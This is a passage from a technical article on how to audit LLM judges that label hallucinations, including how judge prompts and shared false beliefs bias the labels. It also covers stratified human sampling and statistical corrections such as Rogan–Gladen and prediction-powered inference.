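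| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36% | 15% | 10% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 12% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% | 27% | 5% | 65% |

The factual prompt reduced false flags and increased false passes for every judge. It was also longer than the strict prompt and included a decision tree, so Valjakka and colleagues tested the effects of the definition and the decision tree separately with GPT-5 mini. Changing only the definition raised Cohen's kappa from 0.41 to 0.71 for short prompts and from 0.31 to 0.74 for prompts with the decision tree. Adding the decision tree to the short factual prompt raised kappa only from 0.71 to 0.74.

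A prompt doesn't fully determine which definition a judge applies. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar labels with both prompts, while GPT-5.4 followed the strict wording much more literally. A researcher who switches judges but keeps the prompt may therefore change the definition without noticing.

The definition of hallucination also affects what an audit can find. If people label factual errors and the judge labels unsupported claims, many of their disagreements will not come from mistakes about facts. If both look only for support in a reference, they can agree almost perfectly without checking whether the unsupported details are true. Valjakka and colleagues warn that such agreement does not validate labels meant to measure factual correctness.

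Bang and colleagues use a third definition, under which a statement is a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it received. A model whose training ended in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 this was false, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it matched the training data. A popular myth learned in training would not count either, so a judge that accepted it would be right under this definition but wrong under the factual one. Auditors looking for shared false beliefs therefore have to check whether a statement is true, regardless of where the model learned it.

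### Do judges miss their own hallucinations most?

Two of the seven judges, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, also wrote some of the answers. Models usually accept many of their own claims when they judge them, so these cases come closest to testing a judge on false claims it would make itself. The table shows the share of each model's hallucinated answers that the judges accepted with the factual prompt.

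| Judge | Llama's hallucinations | Gemma's hallucinations | Mistral's hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 15% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 18% | 13% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 18% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano | 21% | 22% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | 31% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | **33% (own)** | 40% |
| Llama-3-8B | **63% (own)** | 51% | 76% |

With this prompt, Llama was a poor judge of both its own answers and Mistral's. It accepted 85 of its own 134 hallucinated answers (63%) and a larger share of Mistral's, 117 of 153 (76%).

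Llama may still have been lenient toward its own answers. The other six judges all accepted a larger share of Gemma's hallucinations than of Llama's, by 1 to 6 percentage points. Llama instead accepted a larger share of its own, by 12 points. This difference is only about twice its standard error, with 134 and 114 hallucinated answers, so it is suggestive at best. Gemma shows no clear sign of the same leniency. It accepted 6 points more of its own hallucinations than of Llama's, but the gap was 5 points for Qwen, which had written none of the answers.

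These results don't show how a judge would label its own false claims without reference answers. The references often contradicted the false claim directly, and Krumdick and colleagues found that human-written references greatly improved judges' verdicts on questions the judges themselves had answered wrongly. Without references, a judge could find it much harder to catch its own hallucinations.

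The judges also disagreed with the person more often on long answers. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A single false detail makes the whole answer count as hallucinated, and a long answer has more details to overlook. Obeso and colleagues' pipeline labels individual entities, which should reduce this problem, but Claude still has to find those entities in a text of many paragraphs.

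### Why planted errors are a weak test of shared beliefs

Planting errors in an audit lets the researcher know exactly where they are, but it may overstate how well a judge detects natural hallucinations. If a researcher changes a birth year from 1912 to 1921, the judge is unlikely to have learned the false year, because the researcher chose it without regard to the judge's training. A natural hallucination is a claim that was plausible given what the studied model had learned, so a judge trained on similar text may accept it too.

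In the earlier notation, B = 1 when the judge would make the same false claim closed-book. B is almost always 0 for planted errors, so a test that uses them measures roughly P(J = 0 | Y = 1, B = 0), the false-pass rate on claims the judge doesn't already believe, and can't measure Δ. In the earlier made-up example, one judge passed 67% of the false claims it believed and 8% of the others, or 20% overall. If planted errors were otherwise as hard to catch as natural ones, the test would put this judge's false-pass rate at about 8%.

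Planted errors can also make a judge look worse than it is, because a single changed digit in an accurate passage may be easier to overlook than an entirely invented career. Planted errors can be harder or easier to find than natural ones, but either way they reveal little about the beliefs a judge shares with the model whose output it labels.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* tests hallucination detectors on HaluEval, whose wrong answers GPT-3.5 wrote on request, and on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, which contain mistakes that models made naturally. The table compares a detector fine-tuned separately on each dataset with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which acted as a judge without training on any of them.

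| Dataset | Hallucinations | Fine-tuned detector, F1 | Fine-tuned detector, share caught | Judge, F1 | Judge, share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Written on request | 0.996 | 99% | 0.825 | 87% |
| RAGTruth | Natural | 0.671 | 70% | 0.617 | 86% |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.663 | 77% | 0.694 | 82% |

The fine-tuned detector was almost perfect on requested hallucinations but much worse on natural ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* attributes this to recognisable differences between the requested hallucinations and the correct answers. A probe could also use these differences, so a high score on requested hallucinations would be poor evidence that it can detect natural ones.

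The judge's F1 also fell, but the judge caught nearly the same share of hallucinations in all three datasets. Half of the HaluEval answers are hallucinated, compared with about 35% in TRIVIA+ and even fewer in RAGTruth. F1 tends to fall when hallucinations are rarer, so much of the judge's drop doesn't come from missing natural hallucinations. All three datasets supply a source text, so they do little to test false beliefs about the world.

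Two audits of the same judge, GPT-5 mini, allow a closer comparison. On the ready-made TruthfulQA answers that Fujikawa and Sato used, its agreement with the human labels corresponds to a kappa of about 0.91. On answers that three models generated to TruthfulQA questions, Valjakka and colleagues found kappas of only 0.48 to 0.66 with the factual prompt. The generated answers were often long, and most broke off at the length limit. People also found them hard to label, with a kappa of 0.69 between two annotators. Even so, a judge's score on ready-made answers seems a poor guide to its accuracy on answers that models generate.

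Simple made-up cases were even less informative. Valjakka and colleagues gave seven judges six such cases, including a correct answer with one false detail added. Every judge labelled all six correctly, but Llama-3-8B then accepted 65% of the natural hallucinations.

### How reliable are the human labels?

The human annotators in these audits also made mistakes. For TRIVIA+, 18 annotators compared answers with long documents. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and labels that two annotators agreed on were right 89% of the time. The LLM judge's labels were 74.9% accurate. The annotators labelled sentences and the judge labelled whole answers, so the figures are not directly comparable, but one trained annotator was probably not much better than the judge.

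Agreement between two people is also weaker evidence than it seems. If two annotators are each right 77% of the time, choose between two labels and make unrelated mistakes, the labels they agree on should be right in

0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 92% of cases.

The annotators chose from four labels, so unrelated mistakes would have matched less often and the figure should have been even higher. The observed 89% suggests that people also tend to make mistakes on the same items.

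In the audit by Valjakka and colleagues, a second person independently labelled 300 of the 900 answers and disagreed with the first on 29 (κ = 0.81). If the first person was wrong in half of these disagreements, about 44 of that person's 900 labels are wrong, not counting mistakes that both people made. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each disagreed with the first person on 112 to 124 answers, so perhaps a third of the models' apparent errors were the first person's.

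The judges also appear to have disagreed with the person on many of the same answers. With prompts about factual correctness, the four commercial judges had an average kappa of 0.78 with one another but about 0.71 with the person. If their disagreements with the person had been unrelated, the kappa between two judges would have been about 0.5. As a rough estimate, two typical judges both disagreed with the person on about 80 of the 900 answers, compared with about 18 expected by chance.

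Perhaps half of these 80 cases could be the person's mistakes, because several good judges would all give the right label where the person was wrong. The rest may be mistakes that the judges share, even though the judges come from two companies and had reference answers. The rest could also be borderline answers on which the judges apply the definition differently from the person. Only a careful review of the answers could show which explanation fits each case.

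A judge looks less accurate than it is when the human auditor wrongly rejects a correct label, and more accurate when the auditor makes the same mistake as the judge. Suppose Claude, as the judge, accepts 5 false claims in a sample of 50 because it found web pages with false information. If the auditor finds the same pages and accepts 3 of those claims, the audit counts 2 errors instead of 5.

This could easily happen in the existing audits. The person who checked the 50 spans for Obeso and colleagues used web search, as Claude had. Valjakka and colleagues let annotators use Wikipedia, web search and AI fact-checking tools, although an AI tool could not be the only basis for a label. The researchers did not record how often annotators consulted anything beyond the reference answers. An annotator who consults a language model may also adopt the mistake the audit is supposed to find.

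Re-checking claims on which a judge and human annotators disagree can correct some of the human labels. In 2024, Wei and colleagues, who created LongFact, compared their search-based judge, SAFE, with crowd workers. They re-checked 100 claims on which the two disagreed and found that SAFE was right about most of them. But such a re-check leaves out every false claim that both the judge and the crowd workers accepted, so it cannot find the errors they share.

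## How can an audit measure shared errors?

To find the false claims that a judge accepted, an audit has to check accepted claims as well as flagged ones. Most accepted claims are true, so a small random sample of them contains few false ones. How researchers draw the sample therefore matters as much as its size.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

1. Choose a fixed set of claims by one studied model, such as a probe's test set. Sample the claims that the judge passed and the claims it flagged separately, and record each claim's chance of selection. A further sample of text that the judge left unmarked shows which hallucinations it overlooked.
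2. Ask the judge the underlying question closed-book several times, without showing it the studied model's answer, and record whether it makes the same claim. Also record the subject's popularity and the probe's score.
3. Hide all of this, including the judge's label, from the people who label the claims.
4. Have two people label each claim independently, without a language model and with other sources besides the judge's search results. They settle disagreements by a rule written in advance.

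People who see the judge's label may be more likely to choose it themselves. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form showed the judge's verdict. The researchers later relabelled 59 items with the verdict hidden and got the same label for 94.9% of them. But some of the options on the second form were also different, so they caution that this agreement doesn't measure the verdict's influence.

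Labeling each claim twice is worth the extra work because false passes are so rare that human mistakes can make up a large share of the apparent ones. If people label 5% of passed claims as false, and they mislabel 2% of true claims this way, about 8 of every 20 apparent false passes are human mistakes.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 claims, flagging 3,000 and passing 7,000. People then label 200 flagged claims and 400 passed ones.

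| | Claims | Labelled by people | Found false | Estimated false | Estimated true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 3,000 | 200 | 160 | 2,400 | 600 |
| **Passed** | 7,000 | 400 | 20 | 350 | 6,650 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 600 | 180 | 2,750 | 7,250 |

Each labelled claim represents 15 claims if the judge flagged it and 17.5 if the judge passed it. About 2,750 claims are hallucinated, so the false-pass rate β is 350/2,750, or about 13%, and the false-flag rate α is 600/7,250, or about 8%.

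The 95% confidence interval for β is about 9% to 18%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from having found only 20 false passes. The interval assumes that the sampled claims are independent, but claims from one answer often concern the same subject. Researchers should spread the sample over many answers and group claims by answer when calculating the interval.

Researchers should also decide on the number of labels in advance. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated audits that recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every item. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the runs. The paper gives a wider interval that remains valid however often researchers check it.

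The estimate depends on selecting claims at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives the limits that apply when selection isn't random. If someone had picked the 400 passed claims by hand, the labels would be consistent with anywhere from 20 to 6,620 false passes.

### Too few false passes to compare groups

To estimate Δ, the excess false-pass rate on claims the judge would also make, researchers have to split the hallucinated claims by whether the judge makes the same claim when answering closed-book. Suppose it would make 8 of the 20 false claims it passed and 24 of the 160 it flagged. After weighting, the judge passes 140 of the 500 hallucinations it would also make (28%) and 210 of the other 2,250 (9%), so Δ is about 0.19.

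The 95% interval for Δ runs from about 0.02 to 0.35. The judge may therefore share hardly any errors with the model beyond those its ignorance of the subject would produce, or it may pass believed claims several times as often as others. Splitting the 20 false passes by popularity as well would leave about five in each group.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas for planning such comparisons. A researcher would need about 65 hallucinated claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 28% and 9%. The audit found only 32 that the judge believes.

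### Oversampling suspicious claims

Auditors can find more false passes with the same number of labels by sampling suspicious claims at a higher rate. A passed claim might count as suspicious if a judge from another company rejects it or if the studied model gives different answers when asked again. Flagged claims that match the judge's own closed-book answer are also useful, because they show how often the judge rejects that answer.

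The table shows a made-up audit of the same 10,000 claims, again with 600 labels. The weight is the number of claims each labelled claim represents.

| | Claims | Labelled | Weight | Found false | False and believed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, matches the judge's answer** | 600 | 100 | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| **Flagged, other** | 2,400 | 100 | 24 | 85 | 0 |
| **Passed, suspicious** | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 58 | 22 |
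| **Passed, other** | 6,000 | 200 | 30 | 2 | 1 |

People now find 60 false passes instead of 20. The judge passes 22 × 5 + 1 × 30 = 140 of the claims it believes and flags 60 × 6 = 360, so the estimates don't change. But the interval for Δ narrows to about 0.07 to 0.30. The simple audit would need about 1,200 labels to get the same precision.

The weights are essential because, without them, the judge would appear to pass 23 of 83 believed hallucinations (28%) and 37 of 122 others (30%), and Δ would be slightly negative.

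The 6,000 unsuspicious claims still need a sizeable sample, because each false pass found there counts as 30 in the estimate. For the most precise estimate of β, the number of labels in a group should be proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its true labels. This gives about 170 suspicious and 230 other passed claims, close to the 200 of each in the table.

Sampling every group equally can be noticeably less accurate than using the best split. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when each group got the same number of labels and 2.5 when larger groups got more.

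A high probe score is a less reliable sign that a claim is suspicious if the probe was trained on the same judge's labels, because the shared errors may then be among the claims with low scores. The estimate would still be correct on average, but less precise.

A positive Δ could also mean that the claims the judge accepts are harder to check. Comparing several judges on the same claims would help with this problem. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered questions from passages with planted errors. Each model then checked all the answers against the original passages. On average, models caught 0.5 percentage points fewer planted errors in their own answers than the other two models caught in those same answers (95% interval from 2.7 fewer to 1.7 more).

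This result is weak evidence about false beliefs, because the errors came from the altered passages and the judges had the correct text. But the same comparison would work with natural hallucinations. If two judges check the same false claim and only one of them believes it, the claim's difficulty cannot explain why that judge accepts it more often.

### Correcting a measured hallucination rate

Researchers can use the audit to correct the share of claims that a judge flags. Let θ be the true share of hallucinated claims and p the share flagged. Then

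p = α(1 − θ) + (1 − β)θ, so θ = (p − α) / (1 − α − β).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper. In the worked example, it gives (0.30 − 0.083) / (1 − 0.083 − 0.127) = 0.275, or 2,750 of 10,000 claims. The formula is useful for new claims without human labels, but adds nothing for claims the audit already covers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges and adds confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both error rates.

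*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. With the error rates above, a limit of 25% hallucinated claims corresponds to a limit of 28% flagged claims.

The correction becomes unstable when α + β is close to 1, because it divides by a number near zero. It also needs enough labels of each kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only 3 human labels for estimating one of the error rates on a film dataset, and three of the four corrected hallucination rates were negative.

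Prediction-powered inference doesn't need α or β. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the average of the machine's labels and add the average difference between human and machine labels in the audited sample:

θ = (share flagged by the judge) + (average of Y − J in the audit),

where Y is the human label and J the judge's, and 1 means hallucinated. In a stratified audit, the second average has to use the weights. In the worked example, the judge flags 30% of the claims. False passes add 3.5 percentage points and false flags subtract 6, which again gives 27.5%.

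If the judge is poor, its labels can make this estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor chosen from the data. For an uninformative judge, the factor approaches zero and the method relies on the human labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates θ and both error rates together. The method chooses the values that make the observed labels most likely, using both claims labelled by people and the judge and claims labelled only by the judge. It restricts each error rate to a 75% credible interval calculated from the human labels. For example, if people labelled 600 randomly drawn claims and found 165 hallucinations, 21 of which the judge had passed, β would have to lie between roughly 10% and 16%.

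This restriction keeps a small sample from producing implausible error rates. On toxicity and safety labels, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best unrestricted methods. A version that made separate estimates for cases where the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. Shen and colleagues didn't test factual claims. They show that wrong restrictions cause a bias that more data does not remove, so researchers could bias their estimates by using an interval from one studied model for another.

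### When error rates do not carry over

Labelling a new sample for every studied model is expensive, so researchers may want to reuse the judge's error rates, α and β. This works only if those rates stay the same across models, and the beliefs a judge shares with a studied model are a reason to expect that they won't.

Suppose the judge from the worked example flags 45% of another model's claims. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives a hallucination rate of 46% for that model. But if the judge shares more of this model's false beliefs, so that its miss rate β is 25%, the true rate is 55%.

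Ameur and colleagues derive the size of this error. Written for hallucinations, the corrected rate is off by

[θ(β₀ − β) + (1 − θ)(α − α₀)] / (1 − α₀ − β₀),

where α₀ and β₀ are the old error rates and α and β are the new model's. In the example, this is 0.55 × (0.127 − 0.25) / 0.79, or about −0.09. More claims labelled by the judge would not reduce the error.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to grade multiple-choice answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The value of 1 − α − β, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was similar for the two models in maths (0.64 and 0.67) but much lower for Gemma 3 in biology (0.18, against 0.53 for Qwen 2.5).

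Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 in biology, but a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models estimated that it was 21.8 points less accurate, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate human labels for each model correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at 13.7 points.

The judge was especially likely to accept Gemma 3's wrong answers. Gemma 4 and Gemma 3 come from the same family, but this cannot fully explain the result, because Mistral Large showed a similar gap (0.09 and 0.38). Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each studied model and checking whether they differ before pooling them.

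Differences between topics cause the same problem. If a judge accepts more false claims about law than about chemistry, error rates from a mixed sample are wrong for a dataset of mostly legal answers. Estimating separate rates for each topic requires many labels. In simulations with 48 types of task, Ameur and colleagues found that correcting each type separately left an average error of 0.19 with 600 human labels and 0.08 with 4,800. Labelling a random 12% of the new items and applying a weighted form of prediction-powered inference reduced the average error to 0.02.

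### How many human labels can a judge save?

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the true ones. Compared with a random audit that uses only human labels, prediction-powered inference reduces the number of human labels by a fraction of up to about ρ². Here,

ρ² = (1 − α − β)² × θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p)).

In the worked example, ρ² is 0.59, so using the judge could reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate the hallucination rate by up to 59%.

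Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no unbiased method that treats the labels as a black box can do better than this. They also prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge labels correctly at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. In that case, debiasing the judge's labels can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

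If a model hallucinates 50 of 1,000 claims, a judge that is no more accurate than the model makes at least 50 mistakes in labeling them. If the judge catches all 50 hallucinations, its mistakes are all correct claims that it flagged, so at least half of its flags are wrong.

In the worked example, the judge is right on 90.5% of the claims and the studied model on 72.5%, so the limit doesn't apply. If the same judge, with the same error rates, labelled a model that hallucinated only 5% of its claims, ρ² would fall to 0.28. In tests on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

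Dorner and colleagues name two ways around the limit: using tasks that are easier to check than to do, and sampling some items more often than others. The limit is more likely to affect studies of the strongest models than typical probe studies.

Savings can also be small below the limit. Choi and colleagues compared direct random audits with a Rogan–Gladen correction, using eight models as both judges and test subjects. Even with unlimited free judge labels, the correction needed fewer human labels for only 6 of 56 pairs on a text benchmark and for none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting its labels would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

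These savings apply to the overall hallucination rate. They do not make false passes easier to find, because the judge gives every passed claim the same label. An auditor needs a second judge or another signal to choose which passed claims to check.

### What 14 judges and a veto achieved

An audit can add more judges instead of more human labels. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty student programs and judged one another's feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. The judges usually accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they also accepted more than 75% of the invalid feedback.

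The table shows the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6% |
| Majority vote | 14.8% |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing or badly formatted verdicts | 4.8% |
| Rejected if at least 4 of 14 judges object (minority veto), after repair | 2.8% |
| Correction fitted to human labels for five models | 1.2% |

The correction assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every model. It finds the error rates and shares of valid feedback that best fit all the verdicts, while keeping the estimates close to the human labels. Without human labels, its largest error was 15.8%. The correction's 1.2% error is an average over tests that each held out one model, whereas the 2.8% is the largest of six errors, so the comparison favours the correction.

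The veto's estimate is more accurate than its individual labels. It still accepted 69% of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected some valid feedback, but these errors largely cancelled out in the estimate. A probe trained on the labels would learn from both kinds of error. Choosing four objections as the threshold also required human labels.

More than a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by all 14 judges. This could reflect shared errors, but high individual error rates can produce a similar result. If 14 judges each missed 90% of the invalid feedback independently, all of them would miss the same item about 23% of the time. The judges were also evaluating feedback on code, so the results may not apply to factual claims.

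### Retraining and re-scoring a probe

The audited labels can also correct a probe's training. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to apply prediction-powered inference to logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe. The corrected training penalty is

Σ ℓ(hᵢ, Jᵢ) over all claims + Σ weightᵢ × [ℓ(hᵢ, Yᵢ) − ℓ(hᵢ, Jᵢ)] over audited claims,

where ℓ is the usual penalty for a score that disagrees with a label. For a linear probe, the part in square brackets simplifies to (Jᵢ − Yᵢ)(w·hᵢ + b). It is zero when people agree with the judge. A false pass rewards a higher score for that claim, and a false flag rewards a lower one.

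In the worked example, only 20 false passes and 40 false flags would affect this correction, while a probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, so the retrained probe could easily fit accidental features of those 60 claims. It would be safer to keep the original probe and fit a small correction based on its score and the subject's popularity.

Re-scoring a probe requires fewer labels than retraining it. The researcher pairs every audited hallucination with every audited true claim, weights each pair by the product of the two claims' weights, and calculates the weighted share of pairs in which the hallucination has the higher score. The table uses the first audit and made-up probe results.

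| Hallucinated claim | True claim | Share of pairs, weighted | Hallucination scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Passed | 80% | 95% |
| Flagged | Flagged | 7% | 65% |
| Passed | Passed | 12% | 55% |
| Passed | Flagged | 1% | 15% |

The corrected AUC is the weighted average of the last column, about 0.87. If the probe's AUC against the judge's labels were 0.93, the judge's errors would have inflated it by 0.06. In the third row, the probe is barely better than chance at finding the hallucinations that the judge accepted, but this value is based on only 20 false passes.

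Researchers should not test a retrained probe on the claims they used to retrain it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data for training and evaluation makes the errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a way to use a small set of labels for both purposes. A researcher could divide the audited answers into five parts, retrain the probe on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat until every part has been used for testing. All claims from one answer should stay in the same part, so that the probe is never tested on a subject it learned about from another claim in the same answer.
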